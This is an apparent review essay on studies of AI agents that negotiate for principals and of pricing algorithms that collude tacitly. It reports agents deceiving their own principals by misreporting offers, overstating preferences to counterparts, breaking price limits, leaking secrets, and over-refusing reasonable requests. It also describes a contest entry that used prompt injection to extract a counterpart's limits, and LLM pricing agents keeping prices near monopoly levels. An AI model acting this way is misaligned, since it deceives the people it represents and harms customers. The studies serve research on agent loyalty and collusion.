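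To test whether copies reach an understanding through language, Liang and Xu repeated the main experiment with only numerical offers and decisions to accept or reject. The deal rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4% and the captured surplus from 95.4% to 92.8%. Language therefore helped a little. The differences between providers persisted, so friendly messages cannot be their only source. They also persisted when Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompt, although the negotiations then took longer.

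### Contracts that lose money

Both agents had instructions to refuse any contract with a negative expected profit. Agents running on each provider's weakest model still signed such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, which don't reason before answering, and 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which does.

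The pattern of errors in these contracts points to bad arithmetic. In 109 of the 138 cases, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from sales, which is harder to calculate than the seller's costs because demand is uncertain. In the other 29, the seller accepted less than its costs. A principal who discovered such a contract might well suspect collusion, since the agent did exactly what it was told not to do and the other side profited.

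Newer models can make a similar mistake. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Claude Sonnet 5 on both sides. The buyer valued an item at $41.40 and accepted a price of $55, while writing in its private explanation that the deal would lose $13.60 and that it should refuse. Software blocked the trade. Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing price 13 times in 270 negotiations with its copy, and in 11 of these it wrote that it should reject the price. All these runs used a low reasoning-effort setting. An agent that favoured its copy would presumably have had some reason to accept, but these explanations gave reasons to refuse.

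### When copies know each other's limits

Erdogan and colleagues studied whether agents do better when they have more information about the other side. They tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and told every agent to pursue its own gain. Each main market ran on copies of a single model, and a smaller follow-up mixed four of the ten.

One of their three settings was a sale much like that of the laptop. A seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value exchange up to six messages, and the last message can only accept or reject. Under coarse disclosure, both agents learn that a mutually profitable price exists. Under full disclosure, each also sees the other's cost or value. The score for a deal is

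4x(1 − x)

where x is the seller's share of the surplus. An even split scores 1, and a split of 96 to 4 scores about 0.15.

Under full disclosure, both copies know which price would split the surplus evenly, so they could easily agree on it if they were inclined to go easy on each other. Some pairs did split the surplus evenly. Two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 scored an average of 0.92 when they agreed. Two copies of Grok 4.7 agreed 80% of the time under coarse disclosure and 100% under full disclosure, but the average score of their agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17. The Grok copy that made the first offer took most of the surplus on average. Sellers took 98.7% when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did.

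Which side moved first also largely determined the split when there was time for only one offer and one reply. With full disclosure, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when they had to answer one. Game theory recommends that whoever makes the only offer demand nearly everything, since the other side gains nothing by refusing, and the agents did this to copies of themselves.

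In the second setting, two agents with different goods and tastes bartered, and a bad exchange wasted some of the possible gains. Full disclosure reduced the total gains of GPT-6 Sol's copies from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%. In markets where the second agent had more room to exploit the first, the second gained 11.1 points and the first lost 22.5. Full disclosure raised the total gains of Claude Sonnet 5's copies from 72.1% to 85.6%, because exact values helped them find better exchanges.

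GPT-6 Sol's copies seem to have lost surplus because they fought harder for their own principals. Erdogan and colleagues ran a further experiment that supports this reading, using the markets where the second agent had more room to exploit the first. They asked a third copy of the model to propose the trade that would maximise total surplus. When this mediator knew everyone's exact values, its proposals came close to the maximum. The models could find efficient trades, but the negotiators passed them up to get a larger share.

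### Same-model and mixed markets under the same rules

The follow-up used GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3 in all six mixed combinations, on the same markets. Erdogan and colleagues mostly report how much disclosure changed the result, so their main comparisons do not show whether copies did better or worse overall.

In a six-message negotiation, the fifth message is the last chance to make an offer, and an agent can use it to threaten the other with no deal. With full disclosure, GPT-5.1 made a fifth-message offer in 17 of 30 negotiations with its copy and raised its demand in 13 of those 17, or 76%. When it opened against other models, it made a fifth-message offer in 70 of 90 negotiations and raised its demand in 53 of those 70, also 76%. GPT-5.1 was apparently as willing to press a copy as another model. Copies settled earlier more often, but with only 30 negotiations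 this could partly be chance, and the other models may have been slower to agree.

The third setting hints that copies of a model can coordinate better than different models. In a double auction, three buyers and three sellers each name one price without seeing the others' choices, and a buyer and a seller trade only if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. When everyone knew all the values and costs, most models tried to exploit that knowledge, and profitable trades fell through. For Claude Opus 5.5, the share of possible gains realized fell from 94.6% to 64.1%.

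The effect of full disclosure depended on how the models were combined. Markets run entirely on Claude Sonnet 5 lost just 1.6 points, and markets run entirely on Gemini 3.7 Flash improved. When one of these models supplied the buyers and the other the sellers, the loss was at least 4.9 points. Two copies of a model may predict similar prices, so that their bids and asking prices overlap more often. If so, the principals would benefit from the copies' shared habits. However, this is a single comparison, and it is between changes rather than levels.

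### First offers and accommodating sellers

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) examined more closely what determines the price. Six models bargained over a sale in which the seller's cost was 40 and the buyer would pay up to 60. Each model played 20 games in each role against every model, including a copy of itself. The models did not converge on one way of bargaining. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller and badly as a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well as both, and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly as both. These results are averaged over games against copies and games against other models, so they don't show how a model does against its own copy.

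Ríos and colleagues also varied the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit from 10 to 90 in Claude-Claude and Gemini-Gemini pairs. The seller took more than half of the gap when it was small, and the buyer did when it was large. The split was even at a gap of about 50 for Claude and about 65 for Gemini. Splitting a gap of 50 evenly puts the price 25 above cost, so a Claude seller seems to aim for a typical profit without fully adjusting it to what the buyer could pay. A loyal seller that cannot see the buyer's limit might do much the same.

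In another 100 games between copies, the first offer largely determined the final price. The correlation between them was about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. First offers clustered at a few figures, especially 50, although the sellers' costs ranged from 20 to 40. If a seller with a cost of 22 and one with a cost of 38 both open at 50, the opening price reflects the copies' shared prior more than the principal's situation. These games don't show whether the same sellers would have moved further from their opening offers against a different buyer.

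*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a result closer to an agent working for the other side. In this Salesforce study, agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, such as price, delivery, colour and warranty. Each agent had private weights for the terms, and in some conditions one or both also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Both agents always ran on the same model, first Qwen3-235B and then, in a repeat of the work, DeepSeek-R1.

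When only the seller had a list of the other side's priorities, the buyer's result improved and the seller's got worse. The list should have helped the seller, who could concede on things the buyer badly wanted in exchange for a higher price. In their reasoning, the agents identified the other side's priorities early and correctly, but they then made offers that moved towards those priorities without reliably asking for anything back. When a template forced each agent to name a concession and a demand before every offer, single turns looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

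For the seller, this is a failure of representation, and a principal could easily call it collusion. But there are two reasons to doubt that a tie between copies caused it. First, the buyer's agent had the same weights and did not favour the seller in return. When only the buyer had the list, the buyer gained and the seller again lost. An attachment to one's copy should affect both roles, whereas a habit of pleasing customers, which a model could pick up from text about sales, would affect only sellers. Second, in Liang and Xu's mixed pairs, Qwen3-Max also gave away a lot as a seller to GPT-5.2 and Gemini, though that is a different Qwen model in a different game, so the parallel is suggestive at best.

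When each side's result is scored from 0 at its walk-away point to 1 at its best possible contract, the two sides' combined score rose slightly, from 1.096 when neither had the list to 1.148 when both did. The accommodating sellers were therefore giving surplus to the buyers rather than destroying it.

### When only copies have met

Another experiment suggests that a concession can easily go unnoticed. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, by Crystal Qian and colleagues, compared 216 people with language models and with programs that calculated their best move. Each group of three consisted entirely of people, language models or programs, and traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. If one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and another at $0.90, a trade can benefit both.

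In the version with three colours, the better-performing models made 62% of the greatest possible gain and people made 59%. But people often refused offers, whereas the models accepted readily and proposed trades that were generous to the other players. The calculating programs did best, with up to 80% across the versions of the game. The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, so the scores are out of date.

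The design explains how such different conduct could lead to similar totals. In a group where everybody concedes, a player loses a little on its own proposals and gets it back on the others'. A seller's agent can't recover its concessions this way, because it is always the seller. A generous player wouldn't recover them from one of the calculating programs either. Qian and colleagues never put the different kinds of player in one group, so the results did not show what a player loses by being generous.

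Tests against people fill part of this gap. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) evaluates language agents in realistic negotiations, and the developers state in a post, *PieArena Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs*, that their agents outperform trained MBA students. An agent that beats a business student can clearly bargain well, but it could still bargain less hard against a copy of itself. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) announces a study of which of five leading models does best when two agents bargain. It doesn't name the models or the winner, and it gives no results for same-model pairs.

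Results from copies alone can still be useful because both sides have the same skill. If sellers consistently do worse than buyers, the cause must lie in their role, their information, the order of moves or the terms of the game. So even without a mixed pair, more skilful buyers cannot explain why the sellers in the car negotiations were accommodating.

An even split between copies is much less informative, because two tough agents or two soft ones can both produce it. Gemini-3-Pro was the strongest negotiator of the three models, but when it bargained with its copy, the buyer got 54% of the surplus. As a buyer against other models, it got 67%, more than either rival did.

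The same uncertainty applies when the split is uneven. Suppose that same-model pairs sell the $600 laptop for $680 on average, to buyers who would have paid $1,000. The sellers' principals are getting $80 of a $400 surplus. That average is consistent with two explanations. The sellers' agents may be poor at selling, which a better model would fix. Or they may bargain hard with everyone except a copy of themselves, in which case the sellers would get more if the buyers' agents came from another provider.

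## How far a principal's instructions change the deal

If copies of a model follow their training more than their principals, new instructions should barely change the terms of the deal. In the earlier formula for an agent's position, s, the effect of the instructions, would stay about the same whatever the principal writes. A wide spread in s would be evidence against this hypothesis. A narrow spread would support it only weakly, since vague or badly chosen instructions would have little effect on a loyal agent too. The test also requires the two principals to ask for different things, because if both ask for toughness, the effects on the price largely cancel.

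### Project Deal

Anthropic ran its office marketplace, *Project Deal*, in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. It recruited 69 employees and gave each a budget of $100, which it paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what their agent had bought or sold. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they would trade, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each participant's answers went into their agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The agents then haggled on Slack, the office messaging platform, and could not consult anyone.

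The same market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. One of the all-Opus runs was real, but participants learned which one only after a survey. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

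To test the effect of instructions, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and judge which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. One participant wanted the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another didn't want to come across as a haggler. The table compares the effect of such instructions with the effect of the model. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no effect.

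| Change | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive seller, chance of sale | +5.2 percentage points | 0.43 |
| Aggressive seller, sale price after allowing for the asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 |
| Aggressive buyer, price paid | +$0.56 | 0.778 |
| Opus instead of Haiku as seller, chance of sale | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Opus instead of Haiku as seller, sale price | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
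| Opus instead of Haiku as buyer, price paid | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their goods, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which accounted for nearly all of the difference.

The choice of model had a clearer effect than the instructions did. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. In the two mixed runs, 44 items sold once through each model, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average, in a market where the median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

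People represented by the weaker model, Haiku, did not notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, people rated deals by Haiku at 4.06 and deals by Opus at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. A principal whose agent had negotiated less hard against a copy of itself would probably not notice either, so a principal's satisfaction is poor evidence that the agent was loyal.

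The agents did act on their instructions. One participant asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent did so throughout. When another agent offered a folding bike for $75, the cowboy agent wrote that it was wiping away a tear and proposed $55. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they settled at $65. The persona shaped every message, but two copies of Claude might have settled on the same midpoint without it.

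### What Project Deal could have missed

*Project Deal* found no statistically significant effect from aggressive instructions, but its results don't rule one out. For aggressive buyers, the published estimate and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50, and the $2.45 that an Opus buyer saved is well inside it. For an aggressive seller's chance of a sale, the interval runs from about 8 percentage points lower to 18 higher. The results therefore show that the model mattered, but not that it mattered more than the instructions.

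Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have owned different goods or wanted different things. All the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, using money their employer had given them, and Anthropic did not try to make the market adversarial. Aggressive instructions might have helped an agent more against a determined opponent.

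Every agent was also a Claude model, so the experiment can't show whether an aggressive instruction would have worked better on another provider's model. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and only $18.63 from Opus buyers. This difference doesn't establish that copies were lenient with each other, because Opus buyers bargained better in general and the two averages cover different goods.

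### A competition between prompts

In a much larger experiment, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) found that deals differed greatly depending on the agents' instructions. The experiment was an international contest at MIT in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a chair, a job contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other, making 180,098 negotiations across the two rounds. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so both sides of every negotiation used the same model.

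In the chair sale, agents with the weakest prompt gained an average of $9.80 over their outside option, and those with the strongest gained $49.13, counting failed talks as zero. The share of talks that ended in a deal ranged from 40% to 86%. In the rental negotiation, where agents scored points for the terms they won, average scores ranged from 1,378 to 2,460. If common training fixed the terms between copies, these figures should have been close together.

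Another model scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertive pursuit of one's own interests). The next table uses Vaccaro and colleagues' regression estimates to compare prompts that differ by 60 points on one of these scales.

| Negotiation | 60 points warmer, all talks | 60 points warmer, deals only | 60 points more dominant, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
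| Table | +$7 | −$7 | no clear effect |
| Chair | +$4 | no clear effect | +$5 |
| Job contract | +134 points | −40 points | +34 points |
| Rental contract | +271 points | −107 points | no clear effect |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although they usually got a little less from each one. A failed contract negotiation scored only 500 points, so avoiding failure was worth a lot. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes a caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side is cold.

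Two strategies did better than warmth alone. The overall winner had its agent work out its goals, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities step by step before making offers, and then hide that reasoning. It earned the most points in the contract negotiations and left its counterparts with the second-best impression of any agent. Another entry, "Inject+Voss", was among the best at claiming value. Its agent used prompt injection, a message that the other agent treats as an instruction, to make its counterpart reveal what it might offer. Both agents ran on the same model, but that evidently did not stop one from attacking or the other from giving away its principal's secrets.

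However, the contest's design increased the prompts' influence. Vaccaro and colleagues chose the model and its settings partly because it followed prompts faithfully. They also began every agent's instructions by telling it to pretend it knew nothing about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the advice that followed. In pilot tests, this preface made agents follow their prompts much more closely, which suggests that the model's own habits would have influenced their behaviour more without it.

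The gap between the best and worst of 197 prompts also exaggerates what a typical principal could gain. In the chair sale, the standard deviation was $4.59 for the agents' averages and about $31 for single results. The square of the ratio between these figures is about 2%, which is the share of the variation between single negotiations that an agent's own prompt accounted for. The rest came from the counterpart's prompt, the role, the way the two prompts combined, and chance.

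### Different prompts for the same goal

Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with another experiment. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Every participant wrote prompts for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a bonus that rose with the surplus their agents captured. This gave everyone the same goal, so differences in taste should not have affected the results.

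The results still varied widely. A numerical summary of the prompts' wording explained 63% of the variation, and the writers' measured personal characteristics explained about 17%. Better models made little difference, unlike in *Project Deal*. One possible reason is that when both sides have a better model, their gains in skill cancel out in the price, whereas in *Project Deal* Opus often faced Haiku.

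Bronevetsky (2026), summarising a talk by Imas, reports that bad prompts set only strict boundaries, such as a minimum and maximum price, while good ones described a strategy and the overall goal. An agent given only boundaries knows which deals to refuse but not how to choose among the acceptable ones, so it falls back on the model's own tendencies. This may explain some of the cluster of 50-50 splits in the agents' results. An even split was also the most common result between pairs of people, however, so the tendency isn't unique to the model.

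### When agents break a limit

A price limit should be the easiest instruction to follow, because an agent only has to compare two numbers. *The Automated but Risky Game* tested this by pairing nine models, all now old, in every combination, including each model with a copy of itself. The buyer's agent received its budget and the retail price, while the seller's agent received the wholesale cost. The buyer's prompt included the instruction "Only accept the deal if it's within budget; otherwise, reject the offer."

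Buyers' agents running on Qwen2.5-7B still went over budget in 11.8% of cases, and those running on GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3%. The rate was 2.7% for o3, the strongest negotiator of the nine, and 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini, so better negotiators did not always keep to their limits more reliably. Sellers' agents went below the wholesale cost less often, in 0.3% of cases for o4-mini and 7.9% for Qwen2.5-7B.

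No buyer's agent went over its budget when that budget was at or above the retail price. Agents overspent only when budgets were tighter, and some of those budgets were impossible to meet. The lowest was 20% below the seller's cost, so any agreed price would break at least one principal's limit. Both agents should have refused such deals, and an eagerness to agree would explain them without any tie between copies.

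When the budget was 20% above the retail price, four of the nine models sometimes paid more than the retail price. The seller's agent asked about the budget, the buyer's agent revealed it, and the seller's agent then aimed for that number. The prompt had told buyers' agents not to reveal the budget "unless necessary", which left the decision to them. Even without overpaying, agents with larger budgets settled sooner, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest budgets. Some of that gap is arithmetic, because a buyer with a budget below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. But the overpaying shows that an agent can treat a limit as a target. A laptop buyer who authorises $1,000 may end up paying more than one who authorises $850, even though both asked for the lowest price.

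Li and Shi (2026) argue in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* that training teaches models to help whoever is speaking to them, which in a negotiation is usually the other side. They tested 13 models on tasks in which a counterparty probes, flatters or invents deadlines. Nine mostly resisted while carrying out their principal's legitimate requests. These nine still leaked a secret in 12% of runs on the main tasks and 18% on a newer set, and exposed a private limit in 2% and 9% respectively. Three others leaked little but often refused their principal's reasonable requests.

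A prompt with seven loyalty rules kept Claude Sonnet's rate of harmful outcomes to 19.4%. However, making models leak less tended to make them refuse more, and none of the methods Li and Shi tried removed this trade-off. An agent that defers to the speaker would do so whatever model the speaker ran on, so pairing agents that run on different models would not avoid the problem.

### A principal who stays involved

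A principal can keep giving instructions after the bargaining starts. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,200 negotiations across seven games, with eight models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The same model always represented both sides. In some negotiations, one agent could consult its principal, played by another language model, before and during the talks. In the others, both agents had only a written description of what their principals wanted.

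An involved principal raised their side's payout by 13.7% on average. A principal who talked with the agent at the start and then gave non-committal replies raised it by 7.0%, while one who only ever replied with something like "I'll leave it to you" made no difference (−0.3%). The gain was largest, at 35.8%, in a simple sale over one price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In that sale, the agent therefore took more from a copy of itself when its principal had told it more. The gain was only 1.4% in a used-car sale, and for Claude Sonnet 5 the average over all the games was 1.7%, which chance could explain.

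The agents sometimes misrepresented what they had been told. An agent presented a flexible preference as a fixed requirement in 17.4% of runs with a principal, compared with 2.9% without one. One principal described a figure as a target and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. Agents also misled their own principals in 14.3% of runs, for example by misreporting the other side's offer. That rate was 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. None of this misconduct was associated with a better payout.

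### Why numbers get through and tone mostly doesn't

The findings of *Project Deal* and the MIT competition conflict less than they appear to. Dominance, the trait in the competition that most resembles aggressiveness, had no clear effect on the price of the table and was worth about $5 per 60 points in the chair sale. An effect of that relative size would have been very hard to detect in *Project Deal*, which had 782 deals across all four runs and a median price of $12. Warmth and dominance together explained 1% or less of the variation in what agents gained in the competition. The large differences there came from whole strategies, which entrants had tested and revised, whereas *Project Deal*'s participants had a short interview and no trial runs.

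Instructions seem to matter most when they change an offer. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the typical correlation with an agent's payout was 0.39 for its opening offer, 0.18 for making smaller concessions, and only 0.08 for presenting preferences as fixed requirements. Asking prices may have worked the same way in *Project Deal*, where they accounted for nearly all of the extra money that aggressive sellers got. This evidence is confounded, because people with more valuable goods presumably name higher prices. The model also affected the first offer. For the same lab-grown ruby, an Opus agent first asked for $60 and a Haiku agent for $40.

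Telling an agent how patient to be changes the deal less than giving it a number, but more than setting its tone. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, the patience stated in the prompt changed the split, but by much less than theory predicts. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four language models with human negotiators, similarly found that the models aimed for fixed points regardless of their bargaining power. An agent can copy a number straight from its instructions, but patience and bargaining power affect its offer only if it works out what they imply.

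Tone works differently, by affecting how the other side responds. In the competition, warmth kept counterparts talking. But a request to sound tough will not sway a counterpart that focuses on the numbers, and an agent can satisfy the request by changing its words but not its offer, roughly as the cowboy did.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that common training fixes the terms between copies. A weaker claim may still be true, that an agent follows its principal less closely when it faces its copy. For example, telling the laptop seller's agent to open at $1,050 instead of $950 might raise the average price by $40 against a rival provider's model but by only $10 against a copy. Testing this would require varying the instructions and the pairing in the same experiment. *The Automated but Risky Game* varied both, but it gives its rates of broken limits by model and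 budget, without separating copies from other counterparts.

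## How pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement

When competing sellers let AI agents set their prices, the agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages. This collusion usually benefits the sellers the agents represent, and customers pay more. Economists have studied this form of algorithmic collusion far more than any other. Their explanation of it also shows what a buyer's agent and a seller's agent would need to cooperate without an agreement.

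### The temptation to undercut

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulates a market in which four sellers set prices at the same time, period after period. Customers respond according to logit demand, a standard formula that gives each seller a share of them:

share of seller i = exp((2 − pᵢ) ÷ 0.25) ÷ [1 + Σ exp((2 − pⱼ) ÷ 0.25)]

The sum covers all four sellers. The 2 stands for the quality of the product, the lone 1 for the option of buying nothing, and 0.25 for how reluctant customers are to switch. A unit costs 1 to make, so a seller's profit is its share multiplied by the difference between its price and 1.

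| Prices | Profit of one seller | Profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All four charge 1.33, the Nash price | 0.0815 | 0.0815 |
| All four charge 2.05, the monopoly price | 0.2011 | 0.2011 |
| One charges 1.60, the others 2.05 | 0.355 | 0.10 |

Each seller earns about 2.5 times as much profit at the monopoly price as at the Nash price. Customers who still buy pay more, and the share who buy nothing rises from under 2% to almost 24%.

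The last row shows that a seller earns the most by cutting its price to about 1.60 while its rivals hold theirs at 2.05. It then makes 0.355, and each rival's earnings halve. If the sellers met only once, they would all have this incentive to undercut, and the price would fall to 1.33.

Repetition can remove the temptation. Suppose the sellers respond to any cut by charging the Nash price forever, a strategy that economists call grim trigger. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. A seller then compares two streams of profit:

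- keeping the price: 0.2011 ÷ (1 − δ)
- undercutting: 0.355 + 0.0815 × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Keeping the price is at least as good when

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) ÷ (deviation profit − Nash profit)

which here is (0.355 − 0.2011) ÷ (0.355 − 0.0815), or about 0.56. With two sellers and the same kind of demand, the threshold is only about 0.4. A larger number of sellers makes collusion harder because the one that undercuts has more rivals to take customers from.

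Real firms pass this test easily. A firm that changes its prices daily and discounts future profits by 5% a year has a daily δ of about 0.9999. Slow detection is a more serious obstacle to keeping prices high. If rivals take ten periods to react, the undercutter earns 0.355 in each of those periods, and the threshold for δ rises to about 0.94. Software that monitors rivals' prices removes most of this delay.

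The punishment doesn't have to last forever either. Undercutting gains a seller about 0.15 once, and each period at the Nash price costs it about 0.12 compared with collusion, so a two-period price war is enough to deter a patient seller.

Patience makes collusion possible, but it doesn't make it happen. Charging 1.33 in every period is also an equilibrium, and so are many prices in between, so the sellers still have to find a high price without discussing it. Researchers measure how far they get with the collusion index:

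collusion index = (average profit − Nash profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

In the four-seller market, an average profit of 0.141 gives an index of 0.5. The index can be negative if prices are below the Nash level, or so far above the monopoly level that most customers leave.

### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would find such strategies on their own. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. Each entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging a certain price in a certain situation, where the situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last time. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates one entry:

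new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α was 0.15 in the main experiment. A program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes explores by picking a price at random, and does this less often over time. The programs had no instruction to collude, no knowledge of the market and no means of communicating except their prices.

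Across 1,000 sessions, the collusion index averaged 0.85 with two sellers. It fell to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four, a slower decline than in most experiments with people.

Economists consider high prices collusive only if the sellers also make undercutting unprofitable. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues let the pricing programs finish learning, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. In runs where both had settled at 1.78, the other program cut its own price by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money for the program that made it.

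When the forced price cut was small, both programs priced below it in the next period before prices recovered. A system merely drifting back to its resting point would not cut prices further. Grim trigger, in which a single undercut starts a permanent price war, never appeared, probably because programs that explore at random eventually undercut by accident and would then be stuck in that war.

When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, though it recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Each pair had learned its own convention, which was of little use with a new partner. Two copies of a language model, by contrast, already share the same tendencies from training before they first interact.

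### Strategy or a failure to learn?

Critics doubt that such programs are colluding. An algorithm that rarely tries a lower price may keep its price high because it never learns that undercutting is profitable. In Lee's summary of the dispute, Abada and Lambin, and separately den Boer and colleagues, attribute seemingly collusive prices to too little exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute them to the learning rule. Asker and colleagues find that prices can depend on whether an algorithm also learns from what it would have earned at other prices.

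An older experiment partly supports this objection. Waltman and Kaymak had Q-learning programs choose how much to produce, and the programs held back output, which raises prices. They held back even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, although punishment cannot work under either condition.

Calvano and colleagues ran the corresponding checks on their own programs. Lowering δ to 0.35, below the threshold for two sellers, reduced the index from over 0.80 to 0.16. Up to 0.12 of the remaining 0.16 could come from the grid of 15 prices, which didn't include the exact Nash price. Programs without memory also priced almost competitively. If ignorance had kept prices high, prices should have stayed high in these cases too. Across different settings for learning and exploration, harsher punishment correlated with higher profits (0.76).

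*Algorithmic Collusion*, a later reply by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, attributes the disagreement with Asker and colleagues to how the algorithms explore. It argues that algorithms that explore at random learn genuine collusion, while those of Asker and colleagues explore mechanically. This seems a good but narrow defence of the 2020 result. It implies that the explanation for a high price can depend on a design choice, and firms rarely disclose how their software works.

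Sellers have a reason to replace software that overprices by mistake, because it loses them money, but they have no such reason to replace software that colludes.

Another weakness of the evidence from Q-learning is that the programs learn slowly. At typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or around eight years if they change prices every five minutes. Prices began to rise well before then, but few firms would wait for a program to learn this way in a live market.

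### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied a real market, petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations don't reveal whether they use it, so the economists looked for sudden changes in how each one set prices. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, describe the method in a summary with the same title (2023). The economists tracked how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met the test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

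Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for example by having better managers. To allow for this, the economists used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy for a decision by the brand's headquarters. That decision shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station.

By this method, adoption raised profit margins by about 15%, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. This pattern suggests that adoption weakened competition, because better forecasts of demand would also have helped stations with no competitors.

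After every station in a market had adopted pricing software, each was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price. This result follows partly from the method, which used quick reactions as one sign that a station had adopted the software. But the stations did not become quicker to follow price rises, and the method doesn't explain why they reacted faster only to cuts.

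The timing also fits learned collusion. In a draft with the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) found that margins began to rise only about a year after the whole market had adopted the software. Software that was bad at competing would probably have raised margins at once. The draft put the rise in two-station markets at 28%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

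Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the stations or software firms. They also can't tell whether rival stations bought the same program or different ones, and they recommend a census of pricing software to find out. The German data are therefore good evidence that algorithms can weaken competition, but they don't show whether a shared supplier weakens it further.

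### Language models and the threat of a price war

Language models don't need a long training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in the two-seller version of the same market. Each agent received up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profit, along with notes it had written to itself. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a computer program and a copy of itself.

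Both prompts told the agent to put long-run profit first. The first prompt then repeated that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". In 21 runs with each prompt, both led to prices above the Nash level. The first prompt led to higher prices than the second, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly maximum. The average profit under the second prompt corresponds to a collusion index of about 0.55.

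The extra sentence about selling more gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues later asked agents with each prompt whether lowering the price would increase the quantity sold, they answered yes in all 20 trials. The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on, and a firm could easily choose the more collusive prompt without intending collusion.

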